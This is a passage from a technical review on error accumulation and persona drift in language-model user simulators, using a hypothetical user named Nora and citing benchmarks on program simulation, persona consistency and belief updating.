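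The result depends on four conditions. First, the range $R$ must not grow with the length of the run, $T$. This holds if the score is whether the simulator gets Nora's final decision right. If every turn can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still slower than growth in proportion to $T^2$. Second, the set of candidates must not become more complex as runs get longer. A language model meets this condition if a network of fixed size, with the same weights at every turn, can represent the expert at any length. Third, one of the candidates must match the expert exactly. Fourth, this version of the bound requires an expert who always responds the same way to the same history.

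In experiments by Foster and colleagues, models that imitated a simulated walker and an Atari Beamrider player lost no more over long runs than over short ones. In a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length, and the expert also needed a more complex network for longer strings. Conversation may be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a remark on day 80 can depend on something Nora said on day 3.

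Nora violates at least one condition, because she wouldn't write the same message twice. For experts whose responses vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. This bound still doesn't depend on the horizon when only the outcome counts. When every turn counts, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon, but the growth is linear if no single action changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount. There is also no known set of models that contains Nora exactly. If the best candidate still gets a share $\varepsilon$ of turns wrong, training that only counts wrong turns can lose on the order of $R \cdot T \cdot \varepsilon$, which again depends on the horizon. Foster and colleagues can remove that dependence only by assuming a closer match over whole runs.

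Getting enough recordings is also a practical obstacle, because $n$ counts complete runs. Even with 1,000 candidates and an expert who never varies, the bound requires about 8,500 recordings to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss below 1% of $R$. A real simulator might need fewer, but Nora has only one three-month recording.

### The dispute over exposure bias

Language models have this mismatch at the level of single words. During training, a model predicts each word from the real words before it, but when it writes, it predicts from the words it has already written. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues argued that errors would therefore accumulate along the text, and proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes some of the model's own words into the training text. The supposed weakness became known as exposure bias, and researchers developed many other training methods to avoid it.

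He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, noticed that hardly anyone had measured the problem, and that several of the new methods produced text no better than ordinary training did, or worse. They trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue either a real opening passage or one of its own. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations should be much better after real passages, and the gap should grow with the length of the passage. The scores, mostly based on resemblance to real Wikipedia text, were at most about 1% better after real passages, and the gap didn't widen between passages of 20 and 60 words. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fitted the context, again with no clear trend.

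The model could also recover from much worse damage. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the opening passage, the next stretch of text scored 6 to 10% worse, but the gap shrank as the model kept writing.

Another of their experiments comes close to measuring the right-hand bracket of the split. They treated one language model as the truth and trained a smaller one to imitate it, so they could look up the correct next-word probabilities after any passage, including a bad one. Nobody can do this for Nora. The smaller model's error was at most about 3% larger on its own text than on real text, again with no upward trend. On shuffled text it was nearly 90% larger. The smaller model's ordinary mistakes apparently left its text similar to what it had learned from, unlike the gross errors introduced by shuffling.

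This is good evidence against the claim that errors must snowball, but it leaves out the left-hand bracket, the gap between the run's path and the real one. In one sample from the first experiment, the model continued its own opening about Frank Headlam, an air vice marshal, by making him chief flying instructor at a place called Moth City. The prose is serviceable, and a later sentence can follow smoothly from it without returning to the facts of Headlam's life. A simulated Nora could likewise sound like a person again without returning to 0.50. He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignored the preceding text altogether would have no exposure bias and would pass their test easily.

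### Forty calls to a small program

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests only whether language models can keep facts straight as they simulate small Python programs, including a bank ledger, a shopping cart and a file system. Each of the 255 scenarios gives the model the program's code, a record of earlier calls and responses, and one change to the code or the stored data. The model then predicts the responses to 40 further calls, one at a time. A prediction counts only if it exactly matches the response produced by running the program.

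Zhang ran a free-running and a teacher-forced version, each with the 20 most recent calls in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | Teacher-forced, all calls | Free-running, all calls | Free-running, calls 1–10 | Free-running, calls 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 75.1 | 57.5 | 66.9 | 53.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 43.8 | 53.3 | 39.2 |
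| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.8 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 24.4 |

Half of the free runs had gone wrong by call 2 or 3, depending on the model. After ten calls, at most 9.8% were still exact, and only DeepSeek completed any run without an error (1.2% of them). These figures mostly reflect poor one-step accuracy rather than compounding, because a free run contains only correct responses until its first mistake, just like a teacher-forced one. If errors were independent, DeepSeek's teacher-forced accuracy of 75.1% would leave about 6% of runs exact after ten calls.

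The better evidence of compounding is the gap of 18 to 32 points between the teacher-forced and free-running scores, since the two tests differ only in whether the earlier responses are correct. Accuracy also falls by 13 to 16 points from the first ten calls to the last twenty, but Zhang gives no teacher-forced scores for those ranges, so some of that fall may be because later calls are harder.

The change to the program affects a minority of calls, 2,476 in all. On these, the models scored 54 to 62% when the prompt showed correct responses to the intervening calls and 25 to 33% when it showed their own. Their own responses were only slightly better than nothing, since the models scored 23 to 29% when the prompt left out the intervening calls. Correct responses help partly because a model can copy from them. A rule that repeats the last response to the same call scores 19% on the affected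 calls when given the correct responses and 2% when given only its own.

Software is a stricter test than conversation because each call has only one right response. If a model gets a deposit wrong, every later balance is wrong until something resets the account. In a conversation, a message worded differently from Nora's may do no harm. Even in software, the models' scores fall less under a looser standard. When Zhang scored only whether a call succeeded or failed, DeepSeek dropped from 92.8% when the earlier responses it read were correct ones to 88.0% when they were its own, and the other models lost 6 to 11 points.

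In other respects the programs are easier to simulate than Nora. The model can read a program's complete rules, but it has no such rules for Nora. As in the robot experiments, the inputs also stay the same whatever the model predicts. The benchmark's error rates therefore don't predict how often a model will err when simulating a person.

### Fresh errors from old ones

A wrong balance on call 30 may be a new mistake or one carried over from call 5, and exact matching counts both as errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two with a simpler task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if an earlier mistake had already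 made the total wrong.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the text alone was the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

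This directly shows one-step error rising with earlier errors, the effect that $c$ represents in Nora's recursion. It need not conflict with the findings of He and colleagues, who measured prose quality and how well a small model predicted the next word, neither of which requires an exact answer. The share of wrong answers also matters. In the prose experiments, too, the models handled their own ordinary text but did noticeably worse after heavy corruption.

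Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their own answers or write out their reasoning didn't fully eliminate it. But Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier history also helped the models that don't think first. In Zhang's experiments, switching on thinking raised DeepSeek's score on the affected calls from 62% to 81% with correct responses in view, but Zhang didn't test it in a full rollout that used the model's own predictions.

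It is also unclear how a user simulator could use this fix. A model can ignore its earlier totals and add everything up again because the words and the dictionary are still there. But what the simulated Nora wrote on day two is the only record of what she was thinking that day. A simulator that ignored it would avoid repeating its mistakes, but its Nora would forget on Wednesday that she had promised her manager an answer by Friday.

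## How simulated users drift from their assigned persona

A simulator's own mistakes can affect everything it reads except the description of the person it is playing. That description stays at the top of the input, but a growing amount of other text also influences the simulator. By day 90, a 300-word description of Nora might be followed by 18,000 words of conversation, much of it written by the simulator. Researchers can measure the resulting persona drift without recordings of real people, because they can compare the simulator's output with the description.

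### Measuring drift

One way to find out whether the simulated Nora is still in character is to ask her. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use three fixed questions, about the values that guide her decisions, how she copes with stress and what motivates her at this stage of her life. The simulator answers them before the conversation begins and again at set points during it. Each later round is a side call, a separate request to the same model with the same description and the history so far, so the questions and answers never enter the conversation. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $u$ is the embedding of the first answer and $v$ that of the answer at turn $t$, then

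$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Drift is 0 when they point the same way and can't exceed 2.

Direct questions may miss some drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models kept answering such questions in character while their behaviour in open conversation changed. The simulated Nora might still call herself cautious in a side call, just after telling the chatbot that she will resign without another job lined up.

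Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, also score the conversation itself, using a second language model as a judge. Let $J(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge finds two texts compatible and 0 if it finds a contradiction. For a description $P$ and simulated messages $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the prompt-to-line score is the share of messages that fit the description:

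$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t).$$

The line-to-line score is the share of messages that contradict nothing the simulated person wrote earlier:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

Because of the minimum, a conflict with any one earlier message is enough to fail a message. For the question-and-answer score, the judge writes $K = 5$ multiple-choice questions from the description, with correct answers $a_k$. The simulator answers them at every turn, and the score is the share of its answers $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ that match:

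$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k}).$$

One of their published dialogues features Ethan Thompson. According to his description, he grew up in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and works as a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. When his chat partner, Alexandra, asks what brings him to this part of the world, Ethan replies that he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge marks this as a contradiction. Alexandra then asks about a memorable rescue, and he contradicts his description again by describing how he climbed down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. His last three messages cover how he joined the non-profit, its work with underserved communities and their bond with the land. The judge accepts all three because they suit a man who cares about nature and community, so the prompt-to-line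 score is 3/5, or 0.6.

The judge reads each message on its own for this score, so it misses that the last three continue the invented career. The line-to-line score would probably be close to 1, because the later messages mostly follow from the first. One wrong sentence, and a partner who asked about it, led to a false but fairly consistent life story. The question-and-answer score would depend on whether the simulator answered a question about Ethan's home town from his description or from what he had told Alexandra.

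The same thing seems to happen over longer conversations. As Abdulhai and colleagues increased the length from 10 lines to as many as 300, two models' prompt-to-line scores gradually fell while their line-to-line scores rose. The researchers suspect that messages contradicting the persona description tend to agree with one another.

The judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. But some of its verdicts are plainly wrong. In another published dialogue, the judge's explanations describe all five of a student's messages as fitting their learning style, yet it marked three of them as contradictions. That dialogue scored 0.4.

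### Why simulators drift

A language model predicts each word by weighting all the earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1, so the persona description's share may shrink as the conversation grows. Leins and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and proposed this shrinking share as a contributing cause. On day 90 of Nora's simulation, the description would make up less than 2% of the text, though a model can give it more weight than its length would suggest.

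Fading attention should affect every persona, so it can't fully explain drift. Abdulhai and colleagues tested three roles: a chat partner getting to know someone, a student with a set learning style and a patient in therapy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the patient's prompt-to-line score fell from 0.74 in 10-line conversations to 0.57 in 60-line ones. The student's score hardly changed (0.85 to 0.83), and the chat partner's rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Scores varied a lot between conversations but did not generally decline with length.

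Training chat models to be helpful seems to explain the patient's decline better, since a depressed patient is neither cheerful nor easy to help. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients who seem cured after only a few turns. Larger models didn't solve this. In a small sample of conversations, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-32B scored at least 0.95 as students and chat partners, but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Errors by the judge may explain some of that gap. It marked down a patient with impostor syndrome for fearing that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down, though that fear seems consistent with the condition.

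If this explanation is right, drift has a consistent direction, like the constant bias in Nora's recursion, so averaging a hundred runs would not remove it. Drift should also be weakest for people who already resemble a helpful assistant. This fits a choice by Leins and colleagues, who simulated students with ADHD and left out the mildest version because earlier work had found almost no drift there. The same tendency to please may also make simulated people agree too readily in group discussions.

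Luo and Laban suggest a more mundane cause, the chat template, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. Chat models are trained to write the assistant's part. When a model plays a client, a shared transcript with fixed labels can present the adviser's messages as its own, and the model may then continue as the adviser. In one of their dialogues, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asks in their second message whether the adviser has considered making a budget. Later the client offers emotional support and the adviser thanks them.

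To remedy this, they relabeled the transcript for each model so that its own messages always appeared as its own and the other model's as its partner's. They compared this with the ordinary labels, changing nothing else. With ordinary labels, human annotators found a client or adviser taking over the partner's role in 9 to 82% of sampled conversations, depending on which two models were talking. With the new labels, the annotators found none, although a model judge still flagged 3 to 24% of conversations.

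The answers to the side-call questions improved less. The largest reduction in drift was three quarters of a standard deviation, for GPT-4o-mini on coping with stress, and DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable change. Better formatting can apparently fix role swapping, but a good part of the drift in character remains. Luo and Laban also propose a feedback loop in which each model imitates the other's slips. They did not test it separately, but it would be one way for the errors in Nora's history to produce new ones.

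### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a fixed level instead of growing throughout a conversation. They had three open models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen 2 7B, play customers of shops and airlines for about ten turns. At every turn they gave the same history and the same customer goal to GPT-4.1, their stand-in for an ideal simulator, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next words. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

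$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

where $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the customer model gives to a continuation $y$ and $p_t(y)$ is GPT-4.1's. It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. For the simulated customers it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9, depending on the model, and stayed within a fairly narrow band from the early turns to the late ones.

Dongre and colleagues also ran an eight-turn task in which a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while new requests increasingly conflicted with them. To show that something pulls drift back, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

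$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t.$$

The slope $b$ was negative in every case, from −0.96 to −2.44, so divergence tended to fall after a high value. Judging by the levels, these fits come from the rewriting task. If so, each line was fitted to seven changes.

A negative slope does not require a force that pulls anything back. After a six, the next throw of a die is lower by 2.5 on average, and nothing has pushed it down. Suppose the divergence is a fixed level plus independent noise, $D_t = m + \varepsilon_t$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The change is then $\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t$, and the expected slope is

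$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t,\; \varepsilon_t)}{\text{Var}(\varepsilon_t)} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1.$$

If there were only noise, the fitted line should explain half of the variation in the changes. Without reminders, the fits for GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama are almost exactly what pure noise would give, with slopes of −0.96 and −1.05 and each line explaining 49% of the variation.

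Rearranging the fitted equation gives $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)\,D_t$, so the growth factor is $L = 1 + b$. A slope of −1 means that $L = 0$ and one turn's divergence has no effect on the next. This is a sign of neither accumulation nor active correction, because no divergence carries over to be corrected. The steepest slope, −2.44, implies a growth factor of −1.44. Taken literally, each deviation would lead to a larger one in the opposite direction, and the divergence would never settle. The steep slope is more likely the result of fitting only seven noisy points. Such short series also tend to give negative slopes even when errors accumulate, so the flat averages for the simulated customers are better evidence than the slopes.

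A more basic limit is that this measure leaves out the distance between the simulated path and the real one. Both models read the same history, including the customer model's earlier mistakes. One simulated traveller revealed a date of birth despite instructions not to, and from then on GPT-4.1 was also continuing a conversation in which the airline had the date. If the simulated Nora resigned on day ten, both models would go on to write as a woman who had resigned, and the divergence could be close to 0 while the real Nora was still in her job. The measure resembles the one-step error at the simulated position, with GPT-4.1 in place of the real person.

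Leins and colleagues compared each simulator with its own earlier behaviour and found that drift continued to the end of the conversation. Four current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with moderate or severe ADHD who told a friend about their day at school. Every four turns, four judge models rated the latest stretch of conversation on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum of 54 points. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

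Leins and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A shop assistant's questions may also keep reminding a simulated customer of the goal, whereas the friend did not restate the student's persona. But every participant was a language model, so nobody knows how far a real student's score would fall later in the conversation, after the student had described the day's troubles.

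### Reminding the simulator

The obvious remedy is to repeat the description. When Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6 to 12%. A judge model's rating of how well the customers kept to their profile and goal rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect afterwards may be larger. In the fitted lines, however, reminders lowered the level at which divergence settled for two models and raised it slightly for the larger Llama.

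Leins and colleagues tested the timing and wording of prompts meant to reduce drift in 1,200 conversations. Some simulators received the full description again, and others received a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. The prompts came either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the ADHD score had moved too far from its first value. In another condition, a monitoring model wrote an instruction about whichever of the 18 behaviours had faded or become exaggerated. The last column of the table covers only the period in which the prompts could have an effect.

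| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

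Intervening only after drift appeared was not reliably better than intervening on a fixed schedule, even though it led to more interventions in a typical conversation (four or five instead of three). One likely reason is that the simulated user has already begun to drift by the time a trigger responds. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than giving the short reminder, but the difference was not statistically significant for moderate or severe ADHD taken separately.

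The specific instructions worked far better than anything else. They also had an advantage, because the monitoring model used the same 18 ratings that made up the final score, so it was in effect steering the simulator toward a better score. Its target was the simulator's behaviour in the first four turns, which may not have accurately represented a student with ADHD. Even with the specific instructions, the score dropped by almost eight points, mostly before the first correction could take effect.

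Each prompt stayed in the input for a single reply, and its effect did not last. On the fixed schedules, the score barely changed over stretches that included a prompt and fell by about five points over stretches that did not, though the five-point drop includes the steep early decline. A developer could easily repeat Nora's description before every message, which would keep the simulator close to Nora as she was on day one.

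### Training for consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They collected about 39,000 lines of dialogue in which three small models played the chat partner, the student and the patient. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to imitate these dialogues, then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote whole conversations, the judge checked each message against the description, and training made the messages that passed more likely. The only reward was the prompt-to-line score. For comparison, they also tried KTO, which learns from stored messages labelled good or bad and does not generate new conversations.

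| Role | Untrained | Imitation only | KTO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that inconsistency fell by over 55%. This figure seems to come from the chat partner's score, which rose by 58.5%, while the student's rose by 20.6% and the patient's by 37.6%. The share of messages that contradict the description fell by more than that, by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

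For the simulated chat partner, reinforcement learning did only slightly better than imitation alone. It made the most difference for the simulated patient, where imitation lowered the score, presumably because many of the imitated patients had themselves drifted from their personas. The trained patient scored 0.95 in 10-line conversations and 0.88 in 60-line ones, but with about ten conversations at each length, that decline could be due to chance.

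These scores come from the same kind of judge that supplied the rewards, so the model may partly have learned what the judge accepts. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the improvement. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate other qualities of the trained models' conversations. The patient scored only 40% on adapting to the conversation, compared with 72% for the chat partner. There are no such ratings for the untrained models, so it isn't clear whether training made the patient rigid.

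### Consistent and wrong

Rigidity is likely because all of these measures penalize change. Suppose the real Nora is undecided for 45 days, then learns that she can take her pension with her, and from day 46 writes every message as someone who intends to leave. If her description lists her as undecided, a simulator that predicts all of this correctly contradicts the description in half of its 90 messages, for a prompt-to-line score of 0.50. Every message from day 46 onwards also conflicts with an earlier one, so the line-to-line score is 44/89, or 0.49. Another simulator, whose Nora remains undecided for all 90 days, scores 1 on both measures even though it gets her decision wrong.

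Reinforcement learning on these scores would favour the second simulator. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a static idea of identity and may penalise people for changing their minds with good reason. In the therapy role, they count a patient as consistent if the patient's story stays stable while the therapist gives advice. A developer who tested a therapy chatbot on patients trained this way could not find out whether it helped anyone, because a patient who recovered would count as a failure of the simulation. The untrained patients recover within a few turns, so they would make almost any chatbot look effective.

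The same distortion would affect an estimate of the chatbot's influence on Nora. If consistency training holds her at 0.50 both with and without the chatbot, the difference between the two rollouts is 0, regardless of how the chatbot would have affected the real Nora. The simulation would then be equivalent to the constant guess from the robot experiments, but expressed in more fluent output.

Real people's messages would at least give a simulator examples of people changing their minds, which a judge's verdicts based on a fixed description cannot provide. Real messages are also needed for testing. Asking real clients Luo and Laban's three questions before and after a course of sessions would give a drift score above 0 for the simulated clients to match.

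## How simulated changes of mind differ from human ones

To study how people change their minds, researchers ask them what they think about an issue, expose them to other opinions and ask again. They can then put simulated versions of the same people through the same steps and compare the results. A simulator can start from the wrong opinion, change it too much or too little, or change it in the wrong direction.

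### Three errors over 90 days

Suppose the chatbot argues for resigning, and each day the real Nora moves 1% of the remaining distance from her leaning to 0.80. Without the chatbot, she would stay at 0.50. The table compares her with three simulators that each have one fault. One starts her at 0.60, another moves her 3% of the remaining distance each day, and the third has her react against the advice, moving 1% of the way towards 0.20 each day. The last column gives the chatbot's apparent influence by day 90, relative to a rollout without it.

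| | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Apparent influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Nora | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Wrong starting point | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Updates too large | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Wrong direction | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.32 | −0.18 |

The error from the wrong starting point shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, as the earlier formula predicts for a growth factor of 0.99. It still makes the chatbot look a third less influential than it is, because the simulated Nora starts at 0.60 and has less room to change. A teacher-forced test would not detect this error, because the simulator's predictions are perfect when it is given her real leaning.

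The simulator with oversized updates and the one with misdirected updates both have a one-step error of 0.006 on day one. With oversized updates, the error in Nora's leaning peaks at about 0.12 near day 54, then shrinks because the real and simulated Nora are both moving toward 0.80. With misdirected updates, the error reaches 0.36 by day 90 and is still growing, and the simulation makes a chatbot that persuades the real Nora appear to dissuade her.

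Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) test these abilities separately in *HugAgent*. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. A model must infer a person's current opinion from the interview and predict how that opinion would change if, for example, camera footage were kept for only two days. The benchmark scores the direction of the change separately from its size. When 13 participants answered again two weeks later, the direction of their changes matched their earlier answers 89% of the time, and their ratings differed by an average of 0.68 points on a five-point scale. Even a very good simulator would therefore not perfectly match the answers a person gave on one occasion.

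### Guessing where someone starts

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) reused an experiment on political beliefs. Participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their rating. The researchers gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants and took the models through the same steps.

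The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and those of the people it simulated was 0.31. People's ratings averaged 2.25, compared with 2.55 for models that answer directly and 1.45 for models that reason first. Two thirds of the statements were false, and the researchers suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at identifying the false ones. If so, their ratings partly reflected their own assessments of the statements instead of the participants' views. Two older Llama models produced an overall spread of ratings that was not reliably different from the human one, but they still predicted poorly which person held which opinion.

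Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found the same weakness in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked 391 people in Britain about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. None of the models could produce realistic starting opinions from a person's demographics and personality, nor could they predict people's final opinions without being given the real starting ones.

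A developer can avoid this problem on day one by asking Nora for her opinion. But from day two, the simulator updates from its own predictions, which may be too far from her real opinion for its updates to stay reliable. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". Their experiment covered only one update, so drift over many rounds is an inference. After one update from Nora's real opinion, the simulator's prediction should be much closer to her view than a guess based on her age and personality.

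### Updating from the right place

Participants in Pohl and colleagues' experiment rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. When given the participants' real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no reliable bias in predicting the final ones. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, had an average bias of 0.12 points. This is some of the best evidence for simulated updating, because constant bias is the one-step error that accumulates fastest.

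A bias too small for a one-step test to detect can still spoil a long run. GPT-5.2's average error was 0.07 points, which would have counted as significant if it had been the only model tested. That is less than 2% of the scale, but at a growth factor of 1 it would add up to the full width of the scale after about 55 updates. Pohl and colleagues also found differences within individual topics and sets of comments that cancelled out in the total. They would not cancel out for Nora, who discusses one topic for three months.

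A small average bias can also hide large errors about individuals. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest bias, 0.01 points, but its predictions of a person's rating were off by 0.82 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average error, 0.64 points. That is close to the 0.68 points by which Li and colleagues' participants differed from their own answers two weeks earlier, although that study used different questions.

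The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, usually by a single point. People mostly kept their original rating, but those who changed it tended to move further. The average change was only slightly larger for the models, so it hides most of this difference. The real Nora might stay at 0.50 for two months and then jump to 0.68 after a single conversation about her manager, while the simulated Nora rises by 0.002 a day and reaches 0.68 on day 90. On day 45, the chatbot would be replying to a simulated Nora who is half persuaded, at 0.59, while the real Nora would still be at 0.50.

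Proma and colleagues found that models were also more conformist than people. They correlated each change of rating with the gap between the participant's first rating and the ratings the participant saw. The correlation was 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, though only eight of those differences were statistically reliable. The models also changed their ratings more on average. This may be partly because each model updated from its own inaccurate first rating, and a participant who starts further from the group has further to move. Proma and colleagues reset the models after every round, partly to keep errors from cascading, so their results show little about how conformity builds up.

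In the last step, participants chose whose opinions they wanted to see in later rounds. The average opinion of the people the models chose correlated highly with the human choices. But seven of the nine models that completed this step chose people whose opinions were further from their own than human participants did.

### Groups that agree too much

An exchange with others who are also changing their minds is closer to a real conversation. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,832 people in the United States and put them in 708 groups of four, each assigned one of 107 topics. The topics ranged from whether euthanasia can be justified to whether the planets' positions at birth influence personality. Participants first rated their opinion privately on a six-point scale and explained the rating. In each of three rounds, they then wrote a short public post and chatted for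 four minutes with a different member of the group. Finally, they rated their opinion privately again, so the researchers could tell whether they had changed their minds or only their public tone. Removing incomplete sessions left 2,788 people in 697 groups.

Each participant had a simulated counterpart, which received the person's demographic details, first private rating with its explanation, and first post. The next-message test was teacher-forced, meaning that the model predicted each message from the real messages before it. In the full rollout, four simulated people talked to one another, and after the first posts they read only simulated messages.

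On seven factual topics, the average gap between the simulated and real stances, out of a possible 5 points, was 1.04 to 1.72 in the next-message test, depending on the model, and 1.28 to 1.85 in the rollout. All eight models did worse in the rollout, by 8 to 23%. Most of the error was therefore present even with the real history, though three rounds is a short time for errors to compound. Each simulated person in such a rollout also reads the mistakes of three others, whereas Nora's simulator would converse with the actual chatbot, so only one side would be simulated.

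The more striking failure was over-convergence, in which simulated groups move towards agreement much more than human groups do. Chuang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of opinions within a group. The table shows how much this measure changed for private opinions with three models, each tested before and after training on the human messages. A more negative number means the group moved closer together.

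| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, before training | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
| New groups, after training | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| New topics, before training | −0.08 | −0.47 | −0.67 | −0.62 |
| New topics, after training | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

A language model had assigned the stance scores, so the researchers also had humans label the opinions in 20 groups. Private disagreement fell by 0.11 among the real people and by 0.33 among people simulated by the untrained Llama. The gap was smaller for public opinions, where disagreement fell by 0.12 among people and 0.24 in the simulation. On new topics, the untrained Llama came close to the human figure, with disagreement in public posts falling by 0.10, compared with 0.11 for people.

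One discussion illustrates over-convergence. A participant distrusted mainstream news because billionaires own the large organisations, and still called them propaganda machines in the second round. By then, the untrained Llama simulating this participant had written that corporate control might not be an insurmountable obstacle if news outlets used independent fact-checkers. After training, the model continued to express the participant's distrust.

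Simulated people seem to converge too much partly because they don't hold on to their original position. When Chuang and colleagues removed the first private opinion and first post from what GPT-4o-mini could read, the fall in private disagreement grew from 0.32 to 0.59. The simulators that converged too much also moved most strongly towards the opinion of their first partner. Real people moved far less. In a simple averaging rule fitted to the human data, a person's private opinion moves only about 7% of the way towards the partner's public position in each round. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule can compete with language models at predicting opinions, although it cannot write messages.

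The simulated groups' opinions also moved in the wrong direction. In a sample of 39 groups, people's private opinions shifted an average of 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion, while the opinions of people simulated by the untrained Llama shifted 0.14 points towards agreeing. Making the simulated opinions shift less would therefore correct the excess movement but not its direction.

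Training produced the most encouraging results. Models trained only to predict a person's next message from real histories also improved in rollouts, at least over three rounds. For groups left out of Llama's training data, the average error in private opinions during a rollout fell from 1.81 to 0.98 points. In a matched comparison, the improvement was larger in rollouts (0.87 points) than in the next-message test (0.55 points).

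These gains may be slightly overstated, because Chuang and colleagues used data from the test groups to choose which stage of Llama's training to keep. A realistic average can also hide errors for individual groups. On new topics, training brought Mistral's average convergence in public posts much closer to the human figure, but its average error for individual groups rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81. Each session lasted no more than half an hour, so the data cannot show whether a trained simulator would stay realistic for months.

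### The model becomes part of the result

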